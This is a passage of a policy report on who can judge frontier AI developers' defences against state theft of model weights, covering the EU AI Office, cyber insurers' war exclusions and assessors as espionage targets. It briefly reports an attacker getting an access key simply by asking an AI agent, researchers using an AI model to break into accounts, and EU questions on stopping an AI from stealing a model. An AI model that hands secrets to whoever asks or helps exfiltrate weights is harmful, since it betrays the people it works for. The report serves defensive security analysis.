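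Outsiders can't easily check who at the AI Office can assess security, because the Commission doesn't publish the names of junior officials. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which relays Politico, describes the few who are known. Matthieu Delescluse, who took over the safety unit in January 2026 after about 18 months without a permanent head, has a doctorate in neuroscience and worked on telecoms policy. Simon Möller came from Google. Wout Schellaert had tested models for OpenAI as a contractor, but has already left the Commission. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is now lead scientific adviser, a post that was still vacant in May 2025 (Euronews, 2025). These are good backgrounds for supervising AI companies, but none suggests experience with foreign intelligence services.

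The European Commission seems to know what expertise it lacks. Its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications for about 40 contract posts in 2027 and lists ten kinds of technology specialist. One, "AI Security Specialists", covers the security of model weights, security audits and red-teaming. Another covers AI hardware and its supply chain. None covers protecting buildings or stopping attackers from recruiting insiders.

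The 40 posts will also go to lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. If half went to technology specialists, split equally among the ten kinds, the Office would gain two security specialists. Even those two depend on the EU's 2027 budget, although AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described the expansion as already under way.

The contracts initially last one year and can't exceed six years in total. Applicants must be EU citizens with a working knowledge of two EU languages, which rules out most British and American specialists. Pressure to balance nationalities has also slowed hiring, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, and EU pay is far below what developers offer. According to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, supervising the most powerful models requires more than 150 people, about four times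 as many as the safety unit has.

Greater job security may help. EU institutions are recruiting 254 administrators for cybersecurity and 240 for AI through a competition whose applications closed on 13 October, according to Insider.gr. Candidates take reasoning tests, a multiple-choice test in their field and a writing test, so the Office would still have to ask them about actual cases.

### Outside experts and contractors

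A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office. Members serve two-year terms and have experience in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and AI's effects on society, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Commission chose them after an open call. The AI Act requires them to be independent of AI providers and to publish a declaration of interests, so a client can check for commercial ties.

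The Act also requires panel members to be experts in AI. An investigator who has spent 20 years tracing Chinese hackers through telephone networks might not qualify, while a specialist in testing chatbots would. Before it asks the panel about theft, the Office should find out which of the 60 members have worked on intrusions.

The Commission can buy other skills. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety. One of the six lots covered "cyber offence", meaning how well a model can hack. A further call should give the EU its own capacity to evaluate advanced models for cybersecurity in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse while leveraging its potential*. That call is also for assessing AI's capabilities and risks, rather than how well developers protect their models. To judge whether developers can prevent theft, the Commission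 would have to write a separate tender for security assessors. Firms that have passed the checks for TIBER-EU tests of banks would be sensible bidders, provided they added specialists in hardware security and insider threats.

### European agencies

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports member states, EU institutions and industry. It could help the Office choose contractors and write questions about ordinary security controls. But it is not an intelligence service, so it depends largely on others for knowledge of secret attack methods.

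ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, plan to build a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity. The Commission is also building test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what providers say about their models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Officials could use such environments to learn what a model does, but not whether a spy could reach weights stored in the United States.

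CERT-EU, the team that defends the networks of EU institutions, may be more useful. Foreign intelligence services regularly attack those networks, so its investigators see state intrusions first-hand. Most of these investigators are also in Brussels. However, they already work full-time on defending those networks, and their cases involve government offices rather than AI data centres.

Within the EU, national agencies know the most about state attackers. Dutch intelligence reportedly broke into a Russian hacking group's network in 2014 and watched its members through a security camera. In 2024 the Dutch services published details of Chinese spying software they had found on a military network. France's ANSSI and Germany's BSI also investigate intrusions.

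The Commission can borrow such people as seconded national experts, who usually remain on their home government's payroll. This would avoid the salary problem and the recruitment exams. But the national agency decides whom it can spare and what that person may tell colleagues in Brussels.

### Permission to see classified material

Under the usual procedure for EU staff, only the employer can request a security clearance and a member state issues it, according to a vacancy notice from the EU's space agency, EUSPA (*PNT System and Ground Segment Evolution Project Manager*, 2026). For Commission staff, the Commission's security department then authorises access to classified EU information up to a certain level.

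As in the US, the official also needs a work-related reason to see each document. The Commission needs the consent of the government that supplied a secret before sharing it with anyone outside the group that government agreed to. Panel members and contractors face the same restrictions, and a contractor that keeps classified papers needs approved premises.

Slow vetting is a bigger problem when contracts are short. If vetting took eight months, the recent average for a US Top Secret clearance, someone on a one-year contract would have only four months left to work with the clearance. The Commission could avoid the wait by borrowing people who already have clearances.

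A developer's description of its own defences is normally a trade secret, not a state secret. Officials can read it without a security clearance, though the AI Act obliges them to keep it confidential. They need a clearance only to compare the developer's defences with what intelligence services know about attackers.

### The requests of August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies with the most capable models had to answer additional questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how these companies protect their models and physical infrastructure,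 and how they stop people or AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked what access they give outside evaluators and what they do with security recommendations from outsiders.

These questions are much closer to theft than anything in the White House Accord. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. The Commission had found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews. In October it was still reviewing the companies' answers.

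The safety unit's technical staff and the compliance unit's lawyers would most likely read the evidence together, since the Office investigates in mixed teams. They can ask Abate or the panel for advice. Neither ENISA nor any national agency has an announced role.

The table illustrates how much such readers could assess from their desks. The claims are hypothetical, although some of the controls resemble those developers have described.

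| Claim in a reply | What staff in Brussels could check | What needs a visit or a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Two people must approve access to the weights | The rule, and a sample of approval records | Whether an administrator can bypass it |
| Hardware limits outgoing data | The design, and how long copying the weights would take | Whether there is another way out |
| An outside red team failed to reach the weights | The full report, the testers' names and what they attacked | Whether a better team would have succeeded |
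| The company inspects chips on delivery | The procedure and the number it rejected | Whether the inspection would reveal an altered chip |
| The company vets its engineers | The policy and the size of the vetting team | Whether it would notice a foreign service approaching one |

The middle column is useful because the Office can put the same questions to several developers and compare the answers, which no single developer's assessor can do. If four companies describe how they inspect chips and a fifth only states its commitment to security, even a reader who has never seen an altered chip can tell that the fifth needs further questioning. Employees can also report false answers through the Office's whistleblower tool, and the Commission can interview company staff during an investigation.

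Developers have good reason to answer truthfully. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, whereas New York's maximum penalty for a false claim is $1 million for a first violation.

If a developer's reply isn't good enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It can then access the model, for example through an interface or its source code, but has no right to enter a data centre in Virginia. Officials would need the company's invitation, and the US government might object. The Office and its contractors struggled even to get access to Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets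 its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

The readers should also check which models a reply covers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. A company might therefore describe how it protects its released models and leave out its newest, unreleased one, whose weights a spy would probably want most.

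As a next step, the Office could reasonably ask each developer for its full red-team reports and a conversation with the testers. It could then ask to send two or three specialists to the site where the answers were weakest. In the longer term, it could rely on American inspectors, as European medicines regulators do for many American factories. But the regulators agreed to this only after examining how the American inspectors worked, and the NSA is unlikely to let foreign officials examine its methods.

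### Technical staff and national secrets

Staffing numbers support the view that the Office is better equipped than any other AI regulator. New York's DIGIT had one full-time employee in September, and the larger AI institutes in Britain and the United States don't enforce AI laws. The Office's 38 safety staff should be able to understand a technical reply, notice what is missing and write a good follow-up question.

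The opposing view is that the Office depends on member states for the knowledge that matters most. EU treaties leave national security to those states and let them withhold information if they think disclosing it would harm their essential security interests. Hiring more staff in Brussels doesn't change that, and an official who has never seen a classified report can't say whether a developer's chip inspections would stop the methods it describes.

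The first view is more convincing when the attackers are criminals or insiders, whom the Code names explicitly. With a few more security specialists and some good contractors, the Office could judge most claims about resisting them. The second view is more convincing when the attackers are states, especially if they alter hardware or recruit staff, because the Office needs at least a few people on loan from national agencies to judge whether a developer can resist them.

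The Office would have to choose those people carefully. France is home to Mistral, which the Office also supervises, so an ANSSI specialist who judged OpenAI would be working for the government of a competitor's home country. Specialists from two or three countries could reduce this problem by reading the same reply separately. If each noticed 40% of the open routes, independently of the others, three would together notice about 78%. The real gain would be smaller because European services share some intelligence, so their specialists' judgments would not be fully independent.

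The agencies could also help without revealing what they know. A national agency could give the Office 50 questions for developers, most of them ordinary and a few based on secret cases. Each developer would have to answer all of them, and neither the developer nor the Office would need to know which ones came from secret cases. The agency's specialists would have to read the answers to those few, because nobody else would be able to recognize a bad answer.

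## What cyber insurers can and cannot judge

The risk of paying claims gives insurers a reason to judge a developer's security carefully, but only for the losses they cover. Some cyber policies exclude theft by a state entirely.

### How an insurer forms a view

The underwriter, who decides whether to insure a company and at what price, usually starts with a questionnaire. It covers, for example, whether staff need more than a password to log in, how quickly the company installs updates, and whether it keeps backups offline. The insurer may also scan the company's internet-facing computers from outside and look at past claims from similar companies. For a large policy, underwriters often interview the head of security, and they sometimes hire an accredited tester.

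Underwriters now also ask AI companies for bias tests, evaluation results and descriptions of how people supervise the models, according to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), an interview with David Halbreich, a lawyer who pursues insurers for unpaid claims. These documents would help a model evaluator, but they show almost nothing about whether a spy could copy the weights.

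Halbreich warns that a client's answer can become a warranty, a promise that lets the insurer refuse a claim if the answer is false. Clients therefore have a reason to answer truthfully, but the insurer can put off checking until after a loss. In 2022 Travelers, an American insurer, sued a manufacturer after a ransomware attack, alleging that the firm had wrongly said its servers required more than a password. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

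### How well these methods predict losses

Outside scans can predict ordinary incidents quite well. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu and colleagues measured 258 features of organisations' networks from outside, such as misconfigured servers and outgoing spam. They trained a program on these features and tested it against more than 1,000 reported incidents. It flagged 90% of the organisations that had an incident and 10% of those that didn't.

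Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients and 50 will have an incident this year. At those rates, the program would flag 45 of the 50 and 95 of the other 950, so about a third of the flagged clients would have an incident. That is accurate enough to set prices across 1,000 clients but not to judge any one of them, and an insurer of frontier developers would have perhaps six clients.

Questionnaire answers also give some indication of risk. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh compared its clients' answers with their claims. Companies that had secured the basic settings of their servers and other systems were less than a fifth as likely to have an incident as companies that hadn't. Marsh sells insurance and advice, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. Companies that secure these settings are also probably careful in other ways, so the settings may explain only part of the difference.

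Neither study is good evidence about theft by a state. Reported incidents and insurance claims include only intrusions that somebody noticed. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's weights without being detected, the developer would make no claim and would look low-risk to its insurer.

### Which state attacks the policies exclude

Lloyd's of London is a marketplace where groups of insurers, called syndicates, sell policies. Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023) explains that in August 2022 Lloyd's told syndicates to exclude some state-backed attacks from separate cyber policies starting on or after 31 March 2023, unless it agreed otherwise. They must at least exclude attacks that are part of a war and those that significantly impair a state's security or its ability to function, but they may cover less serious state-backed attacks.

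The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's, has written four model clauses. The table shows how they would apply if a state stole weights in peacetime. This is an interpretation, because no court is known to have ruled on such a case.

| Model clause | Theft of weights by a state in peacetime |
|---|---|
| No. 1 | Excluded |
| No. 2 | Covered up to a special, usually lower limit, unless it does major harm to a state |
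| No. 3 | Covered up to the policy's full limit, unless it does major harm to a state |
| No. 4 | As No. 3, but effects on computers outside the harmed state stay covered |

The Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023) applies to any use of a computer by a state, or at its direction, to "copy, remove, manipulate" information. The exclusion would apply to an engineer who copied the weights for a foreign intelligence service as well as to a hacker. Turk (2024), the chief underwriting officer of Lloyd's, sorts the wordings in use into seven types in *State backed cyber attack wordings*. Only one type excludes all state attacks, so a policy does not necessarily exclude espionage.

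The other model clauses are harder to apply. Under *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, the insurer doesn't pay if an operation has a "major detrimental impact" on a state's security or defence. An insurer could argue that the theft of a frontier model has that effect, and a developer would find this hard to dispute if it had told Congress the same thing for years.

Some insurers have narrowed this exclusion. *Cyber War Clauses* (2025), the association's list of approved wordings, includes several from AIG, Zurich and others that don't apply when an operation affects only the insured company. A developer with one of these clauses might keep its cover even if the theft alarmed the government. *Moving towards clarity*, a guide from the broker Marsh, argues that insurers shouldn't inadvertently exclude state attacks unrelated to war.

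Even then, the policy may pay very little. Cyber policies typically pay for investigators, lawyers, data recovery and lost business, and many exclude the value of stolen trade secrets. A developer whose weights have been copied still has them and can keep serving customers.

### Who decides that a state did it

An insurer using one of these exclusions has to show that a state was responsible. Under *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1*, the original 2021 version of the first clause, the main factor was whether the government of the country where the affected computer was located blamed another state. Until that government decided, the insurer could rely on an objectively reasonable inference that another state was responsible.

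Under the 2023 version, the insurer and policyholder must consider whatever objectively reasonable evidence is available, which may include a government's official finding. Each model clause has a B version that omits attribution, and insurers that use one must explain to Lloyd's how they will handle attribution. Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) puts the burden of proof on the insurer if the government takes unreasonably long to attribute an attack or can't do so.

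If weights are stolen from a data centre in Virginia, the relevant government is the American one, which may know who took them but refuse to say so publicly. The insurer would then have to hire investigators. It may therefore learn a lot about which state carried out an attack without learning how to judge beforehand whether a developer could stop one.

### The Merck case

The best-known insurance dispute over state attacks began with NotPetya, malicious software that spread through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program in June 2017. It reached 40,000 computers at the American drug company Merck and caused more than $1.4 billion in losses, according to Zywave. Merck claimed under property policies that covered all risks not specifically excluded. Simpson Thacher's *New Jersey Appellate Court Affirms That War Exclusion Does Not Bar Coverage* (2023) reports that a consultant for the insurers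 concluded that people working for Russia had very likely organised the attack. The insurers then invoked an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action".

A New Jersey court ruled for Merck, and in May 2023 an appeals court agreed. By then eight insurers were still disputing $699,475,000 (Sams, 2023, *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn't Apply to NotPetya Attack*). The judges held that the war exclusion could apply only if they stretched "hostile" to its outer limit, because the NotPetya attack had hit a civilian firm outside any armed conflict.

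The state's Supreme Court agreed to hear the insurers' appeal, but Merck settled just before the argument in January 2024, as Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024) reports. Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) adds that the terms are confidential. The food company Mondelez had settled a similar case with Zurich in 2022, so there is little case law.

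Merck's victory would help a developer whose policy has old wording. Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Cyber War Exclusions* (2023) reports that some American insurers still used exclusions based on a 1938 text in 2023. The victory would help much less against the Lloyd's clauses, which define a state "cyber operation" and don't depend on the word "hostile".

### How much an insurer has at stake

OpenAI had insurance cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in 2025, according to the Financial Times, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was significantly lower (Insurance Journal, 2025). That cover isn't known to include theft by a state, but it indicates how large a policy a leading developer can buy.

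Nobody outside the developers knows what the newest models cost to train. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's reading of the company's share prospectus, reports that Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company expects to pay one supplier, SpaceXAI, about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. These sums cover research and running models as well as training. A $300 million policy would have covered the whole cost of training Gemini Ultra, which RAND put at nearly $200 million, but if a newer model took $3 billion of computing to train, the policy would cover 10% of that.

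A developer whose model is stolen loses its lead over competitors. An insurer would struggle to price that loss. The thief saves the cost of training the model, but the developer's loss could be larger or smaller than that.

How much reason an insurer has to investigate a developer's security depends on the policy's limit, which is the most the insurer would pay. Suppose a secure developer has a 2% chance of having its weights stolen by a state in a given year, an insecure one has a 10% chance, and the insurer can't tell them apart. The table shows the average yearly cost to the insurer of mistaking the insecure developer for the secure one, assuming it pays the full limit after every theft.

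| Assumed cover for theft by a state | Limit | Average yearly cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
| Investigation and legal costs only | $10 million | $0.8 million |
| A small specialist policy | $50 million | $4 million |
| A large policy | $300 million | $24 million |

An AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more and an AAL-3 audit can cost several million a year, so only the large policy clearly justifies an AAL-3 audit. Each insurer's incentive is weaker than this suggests, because insurers share large policies. Merck's dispute began with more than 30 insurers. If 30 insurers shared the $300 million equally, the mistake would cost each one $0.8 million a year. They would have to pay jointly for one good assessment, and each would be tempted to rely on the others.

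The developer doesn't have much at stake in the policy either. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, more than 400 times the $300 million limit. It could reasonably buy a policy just to impress investors and regulators.

### What insurers did about AI in 2025 and 2026

In late 2025, insurers including AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators to let them exclude liabilities from AI tools, according to *Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts*. In 2026 Verisk, which writes standard forms for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by the middle of that year insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states. Filing an exclusion lets an insurer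 use it, so the figure doesn't show how many clients lost cover.

Brokers objected to insurers excluding AI risks. Marsh told leading insurers in October that doing so would be a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to go elsewhere, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. A few insurers sell cover for AI, but the limits are low. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

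Developers have started to use their own money to cover losses. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI is considering self-insurance. Sellers (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

Most of this concerns harm that models do to other people. Anthropic's October prospectus also lists theft by states as a risk, including through applicants with false identities and employees under pressure. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warns in its discussion of AI disasters that the whole insurance industry may lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover one. For someone who wants an insurer's opinion, a lack of expertise matters more than a lack of capacity, because extra money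 wouldn't fix it.

### Whether better insurers could do it

Some cyber insurers have people with relevant experience. Joshua Motta, who co-founded the insurer Coalition, once worked for the CIA, and a founder of its competitor Resilience served in US Air Force cyber operations. They could ask a developer good questions. But most of their companies' clients are ordinary businesses that worry about ransomware and payment fraud, so the companies mostly use this expertise to prevent those losses.

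Insurers set up for AI do not necessarily assess a developer's security. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has backing from the Lloyd's market, combines insurance with its own standard and audits. The standard is for AI agents that businesses use, so an agent could meet it without anyone examining the data centre that holds the weights. One of the founders, Rune Kvist, used to work at Anthropic, and a client should ask whether he still has Anthropic shares. Insurers often price AI policies by simulating how often a model makes mistakes, which evaluates the model rather than the developer's security.

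Insurers once knew little about hacking, but they could learn from a great many claims. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* describes how the market moved from policies that didn't mention cyber risks, through exclusions, to specialised cover. Optimists can point to that history, but EconoFact explains that insurers lack reliable data on large AI losses, and data on successful thefts by states will probably stay even scarcer.

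#### Public reinsurance

Some industry officials want the American government to provide reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, as a backstop for AI liabilities. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four ways for the government to strengthen the AI insurance market, mainly so that more businesses adopt AI.

The American terrorism insurance programme shows how a backstop can work. Once an insurer has paid losses worth 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines covered, the government pays 80% of the rest, up to an overall cap. The Treasury must first certify that the attack was meant to coerce the public or influence the government. A spy who copies weights is trying to do neither, so covering such theft would need a new law. A backstop would also reduce the insurer's losses from a bad judgement.

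Nuclear insurance is a better model. American reactor operators buy private cover and must also contribute if an accident at anyone's plant exceeds that plant's own cover. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in the safety of the others, and the insurers send their own engineers to inspect plants. If six developers each promised $500 million towards the losses from a theft at any of the others, the victim could receive $2.5 billion. The five contributors would have good reason to demand a competent assessor. The assessor's detailed reports might tell them too much about a competitor's defences, so the pool would have to prevent its members from seeing them.

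### When an insurer's judgement would be worth having

A board or regulator that receives an insurance certificate should ask to see the policy and ask who examined the developer. The insurer's judgement would deserve weight if four things were true.

1. **The policy names theft by a state and pays a fixed sum.** This avoids arguments about which country did it and what the weights were worth. The two sides would still need an agreed outside investigator to decide whether someone had copied them.
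2. **The policy covers thefts discovered late.** Halbreich notes that some policies pay only for claims made during the policy period, and may exclude conduct before a "retroactive date". If a spy copied weights in 2026 and the developer found out in 2029, both the old insurer and the new one might refuse to pay.
3. **The lead insurer keeps a large share of the risk.** An insurer that passes 95% of a $300 million policy to others has only $15 million at stake.
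4. **Specialists in state intrusion examined the developer before the insurer set the price.** They should include people who can judge hardware and the recruitment of insiders, and the client should see at least a summary of what they examined.

If these conditions hold, the price indicates how likely the insurer thinks a payout is. An insurer that charges $30 million a year for $300 million of cover presumably puts the chance of a payout below 10%, since the premium must also cover its costs and profit. If it charged a second developer $6 million for identical cover, the client could compare the two developers using estimates that would lose the insurer money if they were too low.

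Insurance may also discourage honest internal reports. David Sacks, a member of a White House AI task force, suggested that insurers could sometimes refuse to cover a company's directors if staff had reported a safety problem under the White House Accord. He meant this to enforce the accord, but it could make managers reluctant to put problems in writing. A policy should therefore protect a developer that reports a weakness and repairs it by an agreed date, so that the assessor can still find the weakness in the files.

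## Assessors and regulators as espionage targets

A thorough assessor's file contains most of what a spy would want to know before stealing a developer's model weights. It shows where every full copy of the weights is, which security flaws the developer hasn't fixed, and which employees could copy the weights without anyone else's help. If the assessor studied how insiders might be recruited, the file may also show which employees are in debt. Without the file, a foreign intelligence service would need months inside the developer's network to learn as much, and it might be detected.

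Giving the file to an assessor also lets a spy choose between two places to steal it from, and the assessor may be the easier target, since many assessors are small. Developers' defences aren't always strong either. The Indian Express reports that in July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached OpenAI's main code repository. In late October a start-up, Cathedral Systems, said it had hacked into Anthropic's Slack channels.

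### What intruders have taken before

Five American cases show what intruders have sought from security firms and government agencies.

| Target | What the intruder took or could read | Length of access |
|---|---|---|
| FireEye, a security firm (2020) | Tools for testing customers' defences | Unpublished, probably nine months at most |
| US Treasury (2024) | Unclassified documents. The intruder reportedly also reached the office that screens foreign investments | About three months |
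| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (disclosed 2025) | About 150,000 emails | About 20 months, according to press reports |
| CISA (2024) | Possibly chemical plants' security plans | About two days |
| Office of Personnel Management (2015) | Clearance files on 21.5 million people | About 11 months |

The CISA breach is the closest precedent, because chemical plants had filed their vulnerability assessments and security plans through the online tool that the intruder reached. The intruder got in through a remote-access product made by Ivanti. Four days earlier, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to deal with flaws in the same product. CISA had encrypted the plants' files, and it found no evidence that the intruder had taken anything.

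FireEye, a firm that investigated state intrusions, had its own tools stolen, probably by a state. FireEye said that none of the stolen tools contained a zero-day (quoted in Schneier 2020, *FireEye Hacked*), and it released more than 300 countermeasures against them. Organisations that had never hired FireEye still had to check their networks for vulnerable software, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* advised. According to DW, the intruder mainly wanted information about FireEye's government customers. Spies may likewise be more interested in an assessor's clients than in its methods.

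A first report can greatly understate a breach, as happened at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In February 2025, the OCC said that the incident involved a "limited number" of email accounts and that there was no sign of any effect on the financial sector (OCC, 2025). Six weeks later, it told Congress that the breach was a major incident. The emails contained highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC notifies Congress of data breach involving bank information* (2025). TechRadar's *US regulator OCC notifies Congress of major security breach* puts the number of emails at 150,000. JPMorgan and BNY then reportedly restricted what they sent the OCC electronically, so a breach may also reduce a regulator's access to information from the firms it supervises.

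### An AI evaluator in 2026

METR's safeguards looked careful on paper. In February, METR (2026) described physical login keys, a list of approved devices, six confidentiality levels and animal codenames for unreleased models. It also had a SOC 2 Type I certificate, meaning an accountant had found its controls suitably designed on a particular date.

In March an attacker stole one of METR's access keys for public models. A researcher had been running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page that stopped working without warning. The attacker asked an agent on the server for the key. METR disclosed in August that the attacker had used about $600,000 worth of computing credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its own tests also use models heavily, and because the developer had donated the credits, so METR received no bill.

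In May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to frontier models. The hackers probed its public websites and tried to trick its staff. Around the same time, a flaw in a public tool for viewing test transcripts exposed a database of unpublished results, including some from private models that METR had added by mistake. METR had taken the tool offline after the warning, then restored it without spotting the flaw. An independent researcher eventually found the flaw, and METR sees no sign that the hackers did.

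Neither incident is evidence of state espionage, and METR believes nobody took sensitive information. But a state could have used the same openings. In both cases the rules were reasonable, and somebody had put a key or data where the rules prohibited it. A client should therefore ask an assessor to show where every copy of the client's file is, and give that evidence much more weight than a certificate.

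### Recruits, plants and relatives

Governments have recruited technology workers before. In 2022 a jury convicted a former Twitter manager of acting as a Saudi agent, and he received a 42-month sentence. The US Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent* describes a bribery scheme to obtain users' information. The department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* reports that prosecutors have charged three engineers with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies, and allege that some confidential data went to Iran.

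A foreign intelligence service that can't place someone at a developer could try an assessor instead. One recruit there might see several developers' files, whereas an engineer at a developer usually sees only that company's systems.

Former officials are also easier to identify than they may realise. The clearance forms stolen from the Office of Personnel Management listed debts, foreign contacts and family members. About 1.8 million of the people affected, mostly applicants' spouses or partners, had never applied for a clearance. Anyone who applied before the breach should assume that a foreign service has their form. Many of the roughly 150 people estimated to be qualified and available are probably in this group.

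Pressure on relatives is harder to document. PBS reports on an American investigation into online harassment of Saudi dissidents in the United States and their relatives. No similar case involving a security assessor is known, but the method would work on anyone with family within a government's reach. Assessors should therefore be able to report pressure without automatically losing their jobs, or they will hide it.

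#### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors allege that one of the company's engineers planted it about two days earlier. According to Mint's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, the FBI alleged in its complaint that he had been near the room about six times in September without permission to use it, and had used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars. A camera OpenAI installed allegedly filmed him checking behind the television. He has pleaded not guilty.

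The evidence of a foreign connection is weak. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that prosecutors said a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit the engineer for an AI project, but an ordinary job offer might look the same. In November, prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The judge said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," and granted bail.

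Prosecutors also say one of his devices held 540 recordings, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and that his computer contained trade-secret material. An engineer may have such material for legitimate reasons. He is charged only with intercepting conversations. The trial should begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence wants a delay. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

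The case matters to assessors regardless of who planted the device or why, because they learn a lot from conversations. Executives used the room to discuss technical research and business strategy, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. If an assessor had held an interview there about which alarms don't work, a listener could have heard the most useful findings before anyone wrote them down. Assessors should choose rooms at short notice, have someone check them for devices, and leave phones outside, all of which costs little compared with an audit.

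### How the risk grows with each copy

If each holder of the file has a 3% chance of a breach in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* holders has a breach is

1 − 0.97^*n*.

If each holder independently has a 3% chance of being breached, the chance that at least one is breached is about 14% with five holders and about 26% with ten. The 3% is only an assumption, but ten holders is realistic. A lead assessor, three subcontractors, a federal agency, New York's DIGIT office, the Binghamton centre, California's Attorney General, the EU's AI Office and an insurer would make ten.

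Keeping the file longer raises the risk in the same way as adding copies. Five holders who each keep the file for five years have a 53% chance of at least one breach. If one of the five is careless and has a 15% yearly chance of a breach instead of 3%, the chance of at least one breach in a year rises from 14% to 25%, nearly as high as for ten average holders.

Real breaches aren't independent. The intruder got into FireEye through the SolarWinds updates that also exposed several US agencies. When holders share a supplier, the chance of at least one breach is lower than the formula gives, but a single attack may expose several copies at once.

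An assessment can still reduce a developer's overall risk. Suppose a developer has a 10% yearly chance of losing its weights, an assessment leads to repairs that halve this, and a thief who gets the assessment file succeeds in stealing the weights one time in five. If one outside party holds the file, the total risk falls to about 6%. With five holders it is 8%, and with nine it is back to 10%. These results depend heavily on how useful a stolen file is, which nobody has measured, but they support commissioning the assessment and sharing the full file with very few people.

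### Appointing an assessor without adding much risk

A client can put five protections in the contract. Each makes the assessment somewhat less thorough or harder for outsiders to check.

| Requirement | Cost in thoroughness | Cost in public accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Vet everyone who will see the file | It delays the start and may exclude foreign specialists | Whoever does the vetting could exclude critics |
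| Make the assessor meet a stated security level | Small firms with rare skills may not qualify | The remaining firms may be those closest to developers |
| Keep working papers on the developer's premises | The team can't easily use its own tools or compare developers | The developer might read the papers or block access to them |
| Limit copies | Specialists who see only their own part may miss a combined attack | Regulators have to rely on a summary |
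| Set deletion dates | The next team has to start again | Nobody can re-examine a disputed verdict |

Vetting should cover the named assessors and also the administrators and IT staff, who can often open the same files. A government clearance helps but is slow to obtain. Where one isn't available, the client can at least require checks of references, finances and foreign ties.

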